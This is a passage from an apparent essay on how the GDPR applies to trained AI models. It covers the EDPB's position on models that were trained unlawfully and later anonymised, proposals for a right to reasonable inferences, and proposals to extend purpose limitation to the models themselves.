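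In the remaining scenario, the company trains the model unlawfully but makes it anonymous before anyone uses it. The EDPB reasons that if operating the model involves no personal data, the GDPR does not apply, so the earlier breach should not affect the model's operation. If the company then runs the model on new people's data, the GDPR applies to those data, but the earlier breach does not make processing them unlawful. The company must prove that the model is anonymous under the EDPB's test.

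### Does this reward unlawful training?

Suppose an advertising firm collected its click log without a valid legal basis and used it to train a model that predicts clicks from only the advert and the page's category. The finished model holds only averages, and the firm can use it without anyone's reading history. If the data protection authority only imposes a fine, the firm keeps the model, and a fine smaller than the model's value would leave the firm better off for having broken the law.

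The firm would gain less from a click model that uses reading histories. Each time a visitor arrives, the firm needs a legal basis for looking up what that visitor has read, regardless of how it trained the model. If it collected the log without consent because most people refuse, it will face the same refusals when it tries to use the model.

Besides the wording of the GDPR, two reasons support the EDPB's position. Once a model is anonymous, running it does no further harm to the privacy of the people whose data trained it. The position also gives a company that has already broken the law an incentive to remove personal data from its model.

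Authorities can also take stronger measures than fines, such as temporarily restricting the processing or ordering the company to erase the data it used unlawfully. If the company cannot erase only that data, they can order it to erase the whole dataset, the model or both, if this is proportionate. They may consider the gravity of the breach, the risks to people, the amount of data, the cost and feasibility of the measure, and whether retraining would solve the problem.

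It is less clear whether an authority can order a company to delete a model that is already anonymous. The EDPB says authorities can still act against the original training of such a model, and refers to the same list of measures, which includes deleting the model. Yet it also says the unlawful training should not affect the model's later operation. The two statements are compatible if deletion is a remedy for the unlawful training and does not imply that using the model is unlawful. A company would no doubt reply that the authority has no power over information outside the GDPR. National law may go further, and the EDPB mentions an Italian provision that forbids the use of data processed in breach of data protection rules.

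### A right to reasonable inferences

Wachter and Mittelstadt think the main weakness is that data protection law gives people some control over the data that go into an evaluation but very little over how a company evaluates them. A company can also build a profile from anonymous data or other people's data, and the person it later judges has no say over those data. Wachter and Mittelstadt call inferences "economy class" personal data because the rights over them are weaker in practice.

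One proposed remedy is a right to reasonable inferences. Before using a model widely to draw high-risk inferences, a company would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference, why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the purpose, and whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable. An inference would be high-risk if it invades privacy or damages someone's reputation, or if it is hard to verify but a company uses it for an important decision. People could then challenge an inference they considered unreasonable.

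A bank that wanted to judge borrowers partly by how they click around its website would have to justify this before refusing anyone. An applicant could argue that clicking habits are irrelevant to repayment, even if the bank recorded every click correctly. German law once similarly required credit scoring to use scientifically sound methods and relevant data. The 11.9% would probably not qualify as high-risk, so a91 would gain nothing.

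Wachter and Mittelstadt's proposal does not make the model anyone's personal data. They consider letting people control models or prevent companies from building them, but reject the idea because it would disregard the public and commercial benefits of such analysis. Companies could keep their conclusions about a person after hearing that person's challenge.

That restraint makes the proposal more realistic but weaker. An applicant might win the argument about clicking habits and still not get the loan. It is also uncertain who would decide what is "acceptable". Wachter and Mittelstadt do not want companies to assess this alone, and they leave the exact threshold for high-risk inferences open. They acknowledge that the right would have to be balanced against trade secrets, intellectual property, freedom of expression and the freedom to run a business.

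The courts have since partly closed the gap. Wachter and Mittelstadt believed a company could avoid its duty to notify people by drawing the inferences itself, since it would not have obtained them from the person or from a third party. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court of Justice cited a 2024 ruling that data a company generates itself fall under one of the GDPR's notification rules. The judgment also makes it harder for companies to withhold information by invoking trade secrets. But CK's right to an explanation still does not require the bureau to show that its method is reasonable.

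### Limiting what a trained model may be used for

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier (2024), in *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, propose regulating the model itself, whether or not it is personal data. They imagine a university hospital that trains a model on patients' voice recordings to detect depression and anxiety. The patients agreed to medical research, but because the finished model is anonymous, the hospital can sell it to an insurer, which might use it to assess applicants who call its hotline.

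The GDPR applies when the insurer runs the model on a caller's voice. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier consider this protection too late and too weak, because applicants who refuse consent may not get insurance. They see merely possessing such a model as a form of power, because its owner could estimate the mental health of almost anyone it can record. According to heise online's *Philosopher*, Mühlhoff has also warned that companies might use models from marketing campaigns to evaluate job applicants.

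The GDPR's principle of purpose limitation requires companies to collect personal data for specified purposes and not use them in incompatible ways. This restriction ends once the data are anonymised. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier would extend the principle to models, so that people could train, use and transfer a model only for the purposes for which its training data was collected. The hospital could share its model with another clinic but not with the insurer. The insurer could not avoid the rule by training its own model on the anonymised recordings, because anyone who trains a model would have to trace the data's original purpose. Developers would also have to register any model with a high risk of misuse with an authority.

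Many researchers have objected to purpose limitation for large-scale data analysis because the value of such analysis often lies in unexpected findings. If the hospital's model could also detect early Parkinson's disease, a strict limit might delay a useful test. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier answer that limits on reuse would help research, because patients are more willing to share recordings if they trust that an insurer will never profit from them. This argument is persuasive for hospitals, but less so for a general-purpose language model, because its developer may have collected text that millions of websites published for many different reasons.

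Companies could also describe their purposes very broadly. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier criticise the existing principle because companies judge for themselves whether a new purpose is compatible with the old one. Their own rule would need an authority with enough staff to check what companies claim about their purposes.

A purpose limit would not protect people whom a model harms while serving its original purpose. A bank could collect repayment records to assess borrowers, train a model on them and use it for that purpose without breaching the limit, even if the model's predictions were poor. A rejected applicant would need something closer to the right that Wachter and Mittelstadt propose.
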